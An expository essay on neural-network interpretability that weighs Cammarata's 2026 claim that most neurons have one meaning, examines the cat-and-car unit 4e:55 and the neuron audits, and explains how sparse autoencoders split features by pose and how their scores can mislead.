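The following units are hypothetical, but each combines properties that a single test could misread.

A unit may respond strongly to both profiles of a dog but weakly to the front. As the head turns from one profile to the other, the response falls from 9 to 1 and rises back to 9, and the contributions may form two clusters. The unit isn't polysemantic, because the same dogs appear in both clusters. It is invariant to mirroring but not to rotation between the two profiles, so calling it "pose-invariant" is misleading unless the poses are stated. Rendering other animals and cars in profile would show whether the unit detects dogs or anything seen from the side.

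A unit might respond to both the fronts and backs of cars. These views form two clusters, connected by turning the car through side views that don't activate the unit. The unit might respond to front and back separately, or it might detect something they share, such as a pair of lights on a wide body. The shared pattern is the better explanation if covering the lights stops both responses and a bus or a cabinet with two lamps also activates the unit. If neither happens, the unit more likely responds to the two views separately. Both views belong to one object in either case, so the two clusters are no reason to call the unit polysemantic.

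**A unit for shop façades and shelves of goods.** No rotation turns a façade into a shelf, and the two may have no shape in common. Still, photographs in ImageNet classes such as bakery and toyshop can show either, so a classifier could benefit from a unit that responds to both. If the unit detects shops, it should respond to a market stall but not to library shelves or the front of an office building. If library shelves activate it as strongly as shop shelves, it may detect rows of small objects. If it responds only to shops, it is pure at the level of "shop", though someone who counts façades and shelves as unrelated would call it polysemantic.

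A unit can respond to dogs in every pose and also respond to cars. Its response stays flat as a dog is turned, so the second cause shows up only if the test includes cars. Strictly speaking, this unit isn't pose-invariant for dogs, because the definition requires it to respond much more strongly to dogs than to other objects, but it does tolerate changes in the dog's pose. If we apply the definition to each preferred object separately, leaving the other out of the comparison, the unit is both pose-invariant for dogs and polysemantic. Evidence for one property is therefore not evidence against the other.

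### Tests, outcomes and remaining doubts

| Test | If the clusters are views of one thing | If the clusters are unrelated things | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster the contribution vectors | One cluster or several | Usually several clusters | Views can take different routes, and unrelated things can share one |
| Turn an object from one cluster to the other | The same object reaches both clusters | No turn connects them | No turn connects two related objects either |
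| Show every object in every pose | The cluster changes with the pose | The cluster changes with the object | Size or visible texture may change along with the pose |
| Predict the response to new objects | Most objects that fit the description activate the unit | Only objects like the original examples do | A better description may exist |
| Show near misses | Removing one part often stops both responses | Each response depends on different details | Two views may show different parts |
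| Compare activity in later units | Mostly the same later units respond | Different later units respond | Some later units need to know the direction, and unrelated things can have a common use |

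## Whether the cat-and-car unit detects one shape

In 2020, Olah and colleagues concluded that no "subtle shared feature" explains why unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, now disagrees. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for Goodfire, the interpretability company he works for. He argues that cat faces and car fronts share a V-shaped contour, and that most units thought to mix unrelated things have one central meaning.

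### What activates the unit

The idea came from the unit's top examples. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata as saying he had seen this grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show.

He supports the idea with other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The unit's output can't be negative, so this must mean rounded shapes lower the total before the ReLU.

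The flames and pool tables are the strongest evidence here, because a unit that only combined a cat detector with a car detector should not respond to them. The lack of response to the dobermann and the snail is weaker evidence, because they are neither cats nor cars and the older account also predicts no response.

The press reports don't describe how Cammarata found these images, and they give no activation values. If he noticed flames among photographs that activate the unit, then some V-shaped things activate it, but perhaps most don't.

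The person who decides what counts as V-shaped also has to do so without knowing the activations. A dobermann has a tapering muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only the description might have expected the unit to respond to dobermanns.

The 2020 evidence doesn't fit a pure V detector very well. The synthetic images for 4e:55 contain whiskers, and it's unclear why they would if a contour alone were enough to activate the unit. However, feature visualisations don't always show how a unit responds to photographs.

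Cammarata has since softened his claim. The essay originally stated that 4e:55 is "not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that a 30 October revision describes the unit as still detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature. The revised claim is easier to reconcile with the whiskers, but it does not establish how much of the response comes from the shape and how much from the cat or the car.

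### A contour or a pose

In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons", each of which detects one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Such a unit keeps responding when the object changes but not when the pose changes, which is the reverse of how the dog-head unit behaves.

A unit that responded to the direction an object faces would also be pure, because that direction is a latent variable. But a researcher who sorted the unit's top examples by object would call it polysemantic.

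The idea is plausible because many units in the networks that Madan and colleagues trained were more selective for viewpoint than for category. But those networks were trained to identify viewpoint, whereas InceptionV1 was trained only to identify the object.

Unit 4e:55 may be a unit of this kind. Head Topics describes the car as seen from the front at an angle, and lists the nose of a bullet train among the things that activate the unit. A car's outline forms a V only from some directions. If the unit responds to the V, its response should fall as the car turns to show its flat side, and it should fall at different angles for cars with differently shaped fronts. A car-front detector might also stop responding in side view, so the differences between cars are more informative than the fall itself.

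### How a unit could grow offshoots

Cammarata says that many units have no single simple trigger like a V and respond to things with no visible common property. He explains these units by "recursive generalisation", in which a unit first responds to one pattern, then also to something similar, and then also to something similar to that.

His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". It grew to also detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them but means the same as "diy".

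Whether the result is still one concept depends on how we define a concept. Every neighbouring pair in the chain is related, but the two ends need not be. For example, suppose the directions for "iy" and "diy" are 45 degrees apart, and so are those for "diy" and "do it yourself". Each pair has a high cosine similarity of 0.71, but "iy" and "do it yourself" can still be 90 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.

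A common description would have to predict new cases. If the description is "words containing 'iy', and phrases that mean the same as such words", then the neuron should respond to "Riyadh" and to "the capital of Saudi Arabia". If it responds to neither, the description only lists the two known items and explains how they came to share a neuron, which doesn't make them one latent variable.

Cammarata partly accepts this. He proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", on the grounds that the network treats the meanings as similar. So the disagreement is partly about what to call such a neuron and partly about facts. Superposition predicts that a neuron's meanings are things that rarely occur together, while recursive generalisation predicts that a path of similar things connects them.

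Recursive generalisation also implies an order of events in training, which a researcher could test on copies of a network saved during training. If it's right, the neuron should respond to "iy" in the early copies, then to "diy", and only later to "do it yourself". If the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" appear at the same time and the response to "diy" appears last, the neuron didn't develop in the way Cammarata describes.

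Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of things only because nobody has decoded the inputs. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. The strings were in Base64, an encoding that turns "pro" into "cHJv" and "print" into "cHJpbnQ=". When he decoded them, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali turned out to fit too. This is better evidence than the V shape, because anyone who decodes the strings will get the same letters.

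### The audits

The wider claim is based on audits of language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activity can be negative as well as positive. The audit counts these two directions, called poles, separately, which makes a high score easier to reach. For example, a neuron that is positive for cats and negative for cars counts as two successes because each pole responds to one kind of thing, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated things. In the experiments on accidental sharing, the features that stayed together on one unit also had opposite signs. If 90% of poles respond to one kind of thing and a neuron's two poles are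 independent, only 81% of neurons have two such poles.

Head Topics notes that the percentages depend on thresholds. Head Topics and IBTimes UK both call the audit preliminary, and neither reports how many neurons were sampled or who judged them.

The second audit covers GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The sample is large enough, since the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. But the judgement is open to doubt because Cammarata decided what counts as one meaning and is also proposing the theory.

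Press coverage contrasts both results with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. That figure used a much stricter definition of "interpretable" than either result. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and that for 5,203 neurons the explanation captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activations. That is 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

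A neuron can pass the new test and fail the old one. For example, a hypothetical neuron might activate at 10 on one word in a thousand, always for the same concept, and at 2 on a tenth of all words, for a mixture of reasons, and otherwise be silent. Its strongest activations have one meaning, so an auditor might well say that it has one main function. But an explanation that predicts those strong activations perfectly, and nothing else, accounts for only 21% of the variance, because the weak activations are so much more common that they contribute most of it.

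| | 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, small related offshoots allowed |
| What is counted | All neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Who explains or judges | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with AI tools | Not reported |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and an easier criterion, and the rise to 90% also involves using a different model and counting something different. thezvi, who is broadly impressed by the essay, makes the same complaint about the comparison with 90%. Scoring the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons by the 2023 criterion, with explanations from today's tools, would show how much the tools alone have improved.

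The toy-model units that combined one main feature with several weaker ones would probably pass the easier audit for "one main job", so a result of 90% is compatible with a lot of superposition among the weaker activations.

### The follow-up

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. They identify a neuron's strong activations using ablation, which means switching the neuron off and observing what changes. They then describe the neuron's function in ordinary language, and report that such descriptions predict with 95% accuracy when neurons fire.

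One of their neurons fires on the percent sign in "the 1%", but only in text about wealth inequality. The description also covers the neuron's effects by naming the later neurons that receive its signal, which relate to social class and shares of wealth. This description is far more specific than "percent signs" and would be easy to refute, for example by showing that the neuron also fires on the percent sign in a sentence about 1% milk.

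Whether 95% accuracy is impressive depends on how often the neuron fires in the test examples. If it fires on one word in a thousand, always predicting that it won't fire is right 99.9% of the time. If it fires on half the examples, guessing is right 50% of the time, so 95% is a strong result. Even then, a description that is wrong on 5% of the words where the neuron doesn't fire would produce many false positives in ordinary text. In 100,000 words, it would correctly predict 95 of the 100 firings and wrongly predict about 5,000 more.

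Accurate prediction doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, just as it didn't in the experiments with human participants. Someone still has to judge whether each description names a single thing.

Both publications are Goodfire's reports on its own work. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that neural networks are readable. But Cammarata is arguing against a position he helped establish. Head Topics points out that the essay's findings have not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

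### Objections and answers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has made the most specific criticisms. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

This objection seems right about the "iy" neuron and less convincing about the "pr" neuron. Cammarata in effect answers that people who see two meanings are sorting by the wrong categories. He calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron" and suggests describing a neuron without using groups of nouns. This can uncover a real common property, but it can also produce a description so flexible that no evidence would count against it. He mentions a neuron for the sense of righteousness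 when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A description that specific needs a test on new sentences before anyone should believe it.

In Hindustan Times, Nanda also grants that people may understand some of what a neuron does, but doubts that anyone can guarantee a full picture. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something different, even a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This would be a problem even if every neuron were monosemantic, because the meaning of a combination need not follow from the meanings of its parts.

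Cammarata's essay partly answers this by comparing a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece that one understands constrains the pieces around it. He expects larger models to be easier in this respect because their neurons are narrower, and he reports similar results for Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters. But a wrong explanation can also fit the pieces around it, so one would have to show that the method can detect wrong explanations.

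An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon was more enthusiastic, writing that people may remember this as a major moment in scientific history. In his Hyperdimensional essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball considers what would follow if Cammarata is right, but warns that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

### Few neurons per task

Some evidence from outside Goodfire suggests something similar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word separately. Its first version appeared in January, nine months before Cammarata's essay.

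Arora and colleagues asked how many components one needs to account for a model's behaviour, and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Many people had assumed that individual neurons were a poor choice, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, an explanation in terms of neurons has to list all of them, while a sparse autoencoder might capture the feature in a single direction. Arora and colleagues then built a method that uses gradients to trace which neurons cause a given behaviour.

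This is evidence against the idea that language models spread every feature thinly over many neurons, and it removes one reason to prefer sparse autoencoders. But "sparse" here means that few neurons take part in a given task, and each of them may still take part in many other tasks. Suppose ten units account for InceptionV1 recognising a certain cat, ten account for it recognising a certain car, and 4e:55 is in both groups. Both explanations are sparse, but 4e:55 is no less polysemantic. To learn what a neuron means, one would have to collect all the tasks it takes part in and ask what they have in common.

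### The argument, premise by premise

The essay's route from one unit in an old image network to a general conclusion has five premises:

1. The cat faces and car fronts that activate 4e:55 share a V-shaped contour.
2. The contour causes the unit's response, rather than merely accompanying it.
3. Other well-known polysemantic units also have either a common property or a chain of related ones.
4. A unit whose meanings form such a chain has one concept.
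5. Most neurons in modern language models are like this.

Cammarata concludes that superposition was not the main cause of polysemanticity, and that a network's own neurons are its readable parts.

Premise 1 is easy to accept because the pictures show it. The reported flames and pool tables give some support to premise 2. Premise 4 is a choice of definition, and anyone who rejects it, as Nanda seems to, will count fewer neurons as monosemantic on the same evidence. Premise 5 doesn't depend on the first two. The audits could be right about Qwen3-32B even if 4e:55 mixes cats with cars, and 4e:55 could be a V detector even if most language-model neurons are polysemantic.

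The part of the conclusion about superposition also requires that the unit's weaker activations don't carry many unrelated features, and showing that the unit has a main function doesn't establish this.

### What would settle it for 4e:55

The accounts disagree about only some images. Here are invented predictions for three of them, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Image | V shape only | Cats and cars only | Both matter |
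|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cat with a round face | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Car front with a pointed outline | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Car front with a rounded outline | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| V-shaped pennant | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Snail shell | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Testing the unit on pointed cats, pointed cars and snail shells can't distinguish the accounts, but testing it on the pennant can. Flames and pool tables belong in the same row as the pennant. Round-faced cats and rounded cars are just as important, but the reported evidence doesn't include them. Examples are easy to find, since Persian cats have round faces and an old Volkswagen Beetle has a rounded front. If a Persian cat activates 4e:55 as strongly as a Siamese does, the V shape isn't what makes the unit respond to cats.

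An experimenter would choose a few hundred such images before measuring any activations. People who don't know the activations would rate how V-shaped each outline is, from 0 to 1, and label the objects. The experimenter could then fit

activation = a + b·V + c·cat + d·car

to half of the images and predict the rest. For the pure V account, c and d should be near zero. For the account of 2020, b should be near zero. If all three are clearly positive, the revised version of the essay is the closest. The older account should also get a term for cat legs, since leaving out something it always included would make the V account look better than it is.

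Editing single photographs would also help, because photographs of different cats differ in more than their outlines. One can widen the lower half of a cat's face until the V becomes a U, while leaving the eyes and whiskers alone. Editing may itself lower the activation, so a second version of the photograph should be changed just as strongly but keep the V.

Contribution vectors offer a separate check. If 4e:55 detects a V, cats and cars should excite it largely through the same earlier units, which detect slanted edges that meet at a point, rather than through separate units for fur and headlights. The ResNet-50 unit for dog ears and toy windmills may be a precedent for a unit that detects one shape in different objects.

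All of these tests compare explanations that have already been proposed, and both might be wrong. Neuroscientists face the same problem with living neurons. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the researcher Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because people choose the test images and may miss what the cell responds to most strongly. She and Carlos Ponce instead use the neurons' responses to guide the images that a generative model produces. The same procedure on 4e:55 might produce a bare V, a cat's face, or something that neither side has proposed.

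## Applying the tests to directions found by sparse autoencoders

If unit 4e:55 does mix cats with cars, other directions in its layer may still respond to only one of them. Researchers usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An autoencoder can give each view of an object its own direction, a complication that doesn't arise when testing units.

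### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of a layer's activations on one input. The encoder calculates how strongly each direction i is active:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results to approximate x:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these except x to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most directions inactive on any one input. The directions are fixed at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. The number of directions, called the dictionary size, is often several times the number of units.

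In a hypothetical layer of three units, a picture of a cat produces the activations (5, 5, 0) and a picture of a car produces (5, 0, 5), so the first unit responds to both. Describing either picture with the original units takes two activations that total 10. A direction that points along the cat's activations can describe the cat with a single activation of 7.1, and another direction can do the same for the car. The penalty therefore favours a "cat" direction and a "car" direction over the original units.

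Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) expected sparse autoencoders to work in real networks because superposition depends on features being sparse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they applied them to a 512-unit layer of a small language model, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and argued that the typical direction is interpretable.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an earlier attempt to train networks whose own activations were sparse, but the units remained polysemantic. It illustrates the reason with a single unit that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that are each followed by a different word. If the unit fires for one input, the network can predict that word with certainty but must give equal probability to the other three words when the unit is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the network always splits its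 prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to reduce this loss therefore favors the polysemantic unit. Training an autoencoder to reduce squared error doesn't necessarily do so.

### Scoring directions by the similarity of their images

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure whether the images that activate a direction resemble each other. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m from a separate image encoder. If aₙ is the direction's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the monosemanticity score is

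MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Pairs that both activate the direction strongly count the most. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A direction that is inactive on most images would then score close to zero, which doesn't fit the reported scores of up to 1.00.)

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP. They used a "Matryoshka" version, described below, and a simpler one, both with about 20 directions active per image. This table gives the average scores for the Matryoshka version on CLIP's last layer, with two different image encoders:

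| What they scored | Encoder: DINOv2 | Encoder: CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Dictionary as large as the layer | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 times as large | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 64 times as large | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Both encoders rank the four rows in the same order, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produced it. A score of 0.48 is the average for an original unit under CLIP and would be far above average for a learned direction under DINOv2.

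The original units also have almost identical scores. With DINOv2, their average is 0.0135 in every layer tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. A likely reason is that these units are always somewhat active, so after rescaling, a typical image might have an activation of 0.5. If 100 images out of 10,000 activate a unit at 1 and the rest at 0.5, pairs among those 100 images account for only 0.04% of the total weight. The score is then roughly the similarity of two random images, regardless of what the top examples show. If a direction had the same 100 top examples but was inactive on all other images, its score would depend only on those 100. Part of the gap between units and learned directions therefore comes from sparsity.

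A user study provides evidence that doesn't depend on weak activations. For 1,000 pairs of units or directions, participants saw the 16 images that activated each one most strongly and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to over 90% when they were far apart. High-scoring directions look more uniform to people, but asking about similarity also favours a set of dogs that all face the same way over one with dogs in varied poses.

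### How the encoder treats pose

The score has the same weakness. In this invented example, one encoder gives two images a similarity of 0.7 if they show the same kind of object in the same pose, and 0.1 otherwise. A second encoder ignores pose and gives 0.7 to any two images of the same kind of object. Each direction responds equally to everything listed.

| The direction responds to | Encoder that separates views | Encoder that ignores views |
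|---|---|---|
| Dogs facing left | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dogs facing left or right | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Dogs facing left, and car fronts | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the first encoder, the pose-tolerant direction scores no better than the polysemantic one, and both score lower than the direction for a single view. Choosing an autoencoder by this score could therefore favor one that splits objects by pose.

Real encoders probably lie somewhere between the two. Ding could recover viewing direction from DINOv2 and CLIP, and *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on features from any of several encoders can recover how far a written character has been rotated in the picture plane. But *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) finds that pose information is strongest in the intermediate layers of vision models and often lost in their final embeddings,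 so the result of a test also depends on the layer.

A classifier can recover pose from an embedding even when pose has little effect on the score, because a difference between views can be a tiny part of the embedding and still be easy to find. A more direct check is to render one dog's head from several angles and compare the similarity between views with the similarity between different kinds of objects.

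### Separable is not the same as monosemantic

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled concepts in text instead of image encoders, and covers the language models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech, the overlap fell from about 38% for the original units to about 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 directions.

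They also measure how different a unit's activations are for different concepts. If p₁, …, pₖ are the distributions of its activations for k concepts, p̄ is their average and H is entropy in bits, then

D = √[(H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k]

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 classes of text, the average D was 0.41 for Gemma's original units, 0.62 for the 16,000-direction autoencoder and 0.68 for one with about 65,000 directions.

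Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit may still count as monosemantic if it responds to several concepts with clearly different activations. Under the definition used here, a unit that always responds at 3 to cats, 6 to dogs and 9 to cars isn't monosemantic, but its D is 1. The formula can even give a mixed unit a higher score than a unit that responds to one concept. With four concepts, a unit that responds at 10 to cats and cars and at 0 to dogs and birds has a D of 0.71, while one that responds only to cats would get 0.64. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 if all of a unit's activations belong to one concept, but this rule wouldn't apply to a cat unit that also fires weakly for an occasional dog.

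But the measure could be useful for testing pose invariance. If the "concepts" are views of one object, a pose-invariant direction should have a D close to 0, and its activations for that object should be clearly separate from those for other objects.

### What people make of learned directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with learned directions in three online experiments with 481 participants in total. The directions came from applying dictionary methods, a family that includes sparse autoencoders, to the image networks ResNet50 and VGG16. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that most strongly activate a unit or direction, and then find that pattern in new images.

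Participants consistently did better with learned directions than with units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when the comparison used learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50 having more superposition, which makes its units a poor guide to what the network represents.

This is better evidence than an embedding score because people can recognise a dog from either side. But a direction for left-facing dogs also has an obvious common pattern, so some of the advantage could come from narrower directions. Repeating the experiment with new images of the same objects from other angles would test this. People would expect a "dog" direction to respond to those images, and would be wrong if it responded to only one view.

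### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A good score should also reflect something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 directions per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to judge whether the words marked in other examples had activated the direction.

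In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. Explanation scores differed more in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also replaced the input for each word with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. A random network apparently preserves enough of its input for an autoencoder to find directions for particular words, and such directions are easy to explain. The strongest examples for directions in random models did tend to involve only one or a few different words, while in trained models the range of words grew in later layers.

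Anyone who reports a score for learned directions should therefore train the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same data and settings, and report both scores. Heap and colleagues tested only language models, but the same control makes sense for image networks. An untrained convolutional network probably still responds differently to fur and metal, so some of its directions could have uniform top examples, and even a flat tuning curve for a furry head.

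### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge the dictionary, several narrower directions often replace a single one. This is called feature splitting, and it could divide a direction by pose.

Suppose a layer represents a left-facing dog's head as s + v and a right-facing one as s − v. Here s is what the two views share, v is the difference due to pose, and the two are at right angles. If s has length 4 and v has length 3, each view has length 5. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

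| Directions in the dictionary | Sum of activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One for dog heads | 4 | 9 |
| One for each profile | 5 | 0 |
| Dog head, facing left, facing right | 7 | 0 |

A person might want the third dictionary because it separates the object from its pose, but the penalty favours the second, which reconstructs the views equally well with less activity. This happens even though the layer contains a direction, s, that is equally active for both profiles. A rule that keeps only the K largest activations has a similar effect, because the second dictionary uses one direction per image instead of two.

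A larger dictionary makes a split by pose more likely. Many objects can share the same "left" and "right" directions, so the third approach needs only 102 directions for 100 breeds, one for each breed and one for each pose. The second approach needs 200, one for each breed in each pose, and a small dictionary may not have room for them.

A split by breed is just as possible, and which split comes first depends on what varies most in the layer. Aubry and Russell found much more variation between individual objects than between viewpoints in AlexNet's last hidden layer, so a feature there would probably not split by pose first.

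A Matryoshka autoencoder counteracts splitting by dividing its directions into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first two together, and so on, which favors broad directions in the first group. When Pach and colleagues trained one on wildlife photographs, directions in the later groups tended to respond to more closely related species. The average monosemanticity score also rose, from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A direction can thus score low because it is broad, even if it is not polysemantic.

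### Curves that turn and lights that move

InceptionV1's curve detectors are the clearest case of splitting by orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) measured how directions from a sparse autoencoder responded to drawn curves in many orientations. Some directions closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered.

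In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) treat all these directions as parts of a single feature. Their autoencoder selects directions in blocks. The overall size of a block's activation indicates whether a concept is present, and the mix of directions within the block indicates which version. One block stayed active for curves in every orientation, while its mix of directions changed with the curve's angle.

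Fel and colleagues call the many separate directions an artefact of the autoencoder, which seems too strong because InceptionV1 itself has ten separate curve units. But their result shows that the same activations can look like many narrow detectors or one broad one, depending on the method. As a dog's head turns, a block's total activity could stay the same while its mix of directions changed with the pose, so the total would be invariant and the mix equivariant.

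In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train an encoder to give the same activations for an image and its rotated copies, and fit a separate matrix to model how rotation changes the layer's activations. On pictures of simple shapes, this matrix explained more than 97% of the variance in the rotated activations. Classifiers using the resulting directions did better than those using directions from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, although the new autoencoder reconstructed the layer less accurately.

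These experiments rotate or flip images in the picture plane. So does *IRIS* (2026), which uses autoencoder directions to measure what share of a vision transformer's features is selective for orientation. Fel and colleagues come closer to testing rotation in depth. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun, but they did not vary the pose. They found one block that followed the brightness of the scene and another that followed the amount of shadow, whichever object was in view.

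### A pose test for learned directions

There seems to be no published test that records the directions of a sparse autoencoder while an object turns in depth. The tuning-curve experiment for units needs only a few changes:

1. Train autoencoders with several dictionary sizes on the layer that contains the dog-head unit. Repeat each size with different random starting weights, because ordinary sparse autoencoders can find different directions each time, as Bağcı and colleagues note.
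2. Render dogs of several breeds, and other objects, every 10 degrees.
3. Plot a tuning curve for every direction that responds to dog heads, and measure its tolerance and selectivity.
4. Match each direction in the small dictionary with the directions in the larger ones that are active on the same images.
5. Do all of this again on a copy of the network with random weights.

The curves would show what each split separates:

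| The larger dictionary splits by | Curves of the narrower directions | Objects they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Narrow, with peaks at different angles | The same breeds |
| Breed | About as broad as before | Different breeds |
| Unrelated meanings | Any shape | Different kinds of objects, such as dogs and cars |

If the split is by pose, the experimenter should also sum the narrower directions' activations at each angle. A total that stays flat across angles would mean that the directions together cover the range of angles, and that the layer still supports a pose-tolerant readout.

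A drop in a curve may also be caused by the autoencoder. If its training photographs rarely show dogs from behind, it may have no good direction for that view even if the network represents it well. The experimenter should also plot the reconstruction error and the activation of the original dog-head unit against the angle. If the unit stays active at 180 degrees while the error rises and the learned direction becomes inactive, the network still responds to the rotated head, but the autoencoder has failed to capture that response. DUNE avoids this problem because its subunits always add up to the original unit.
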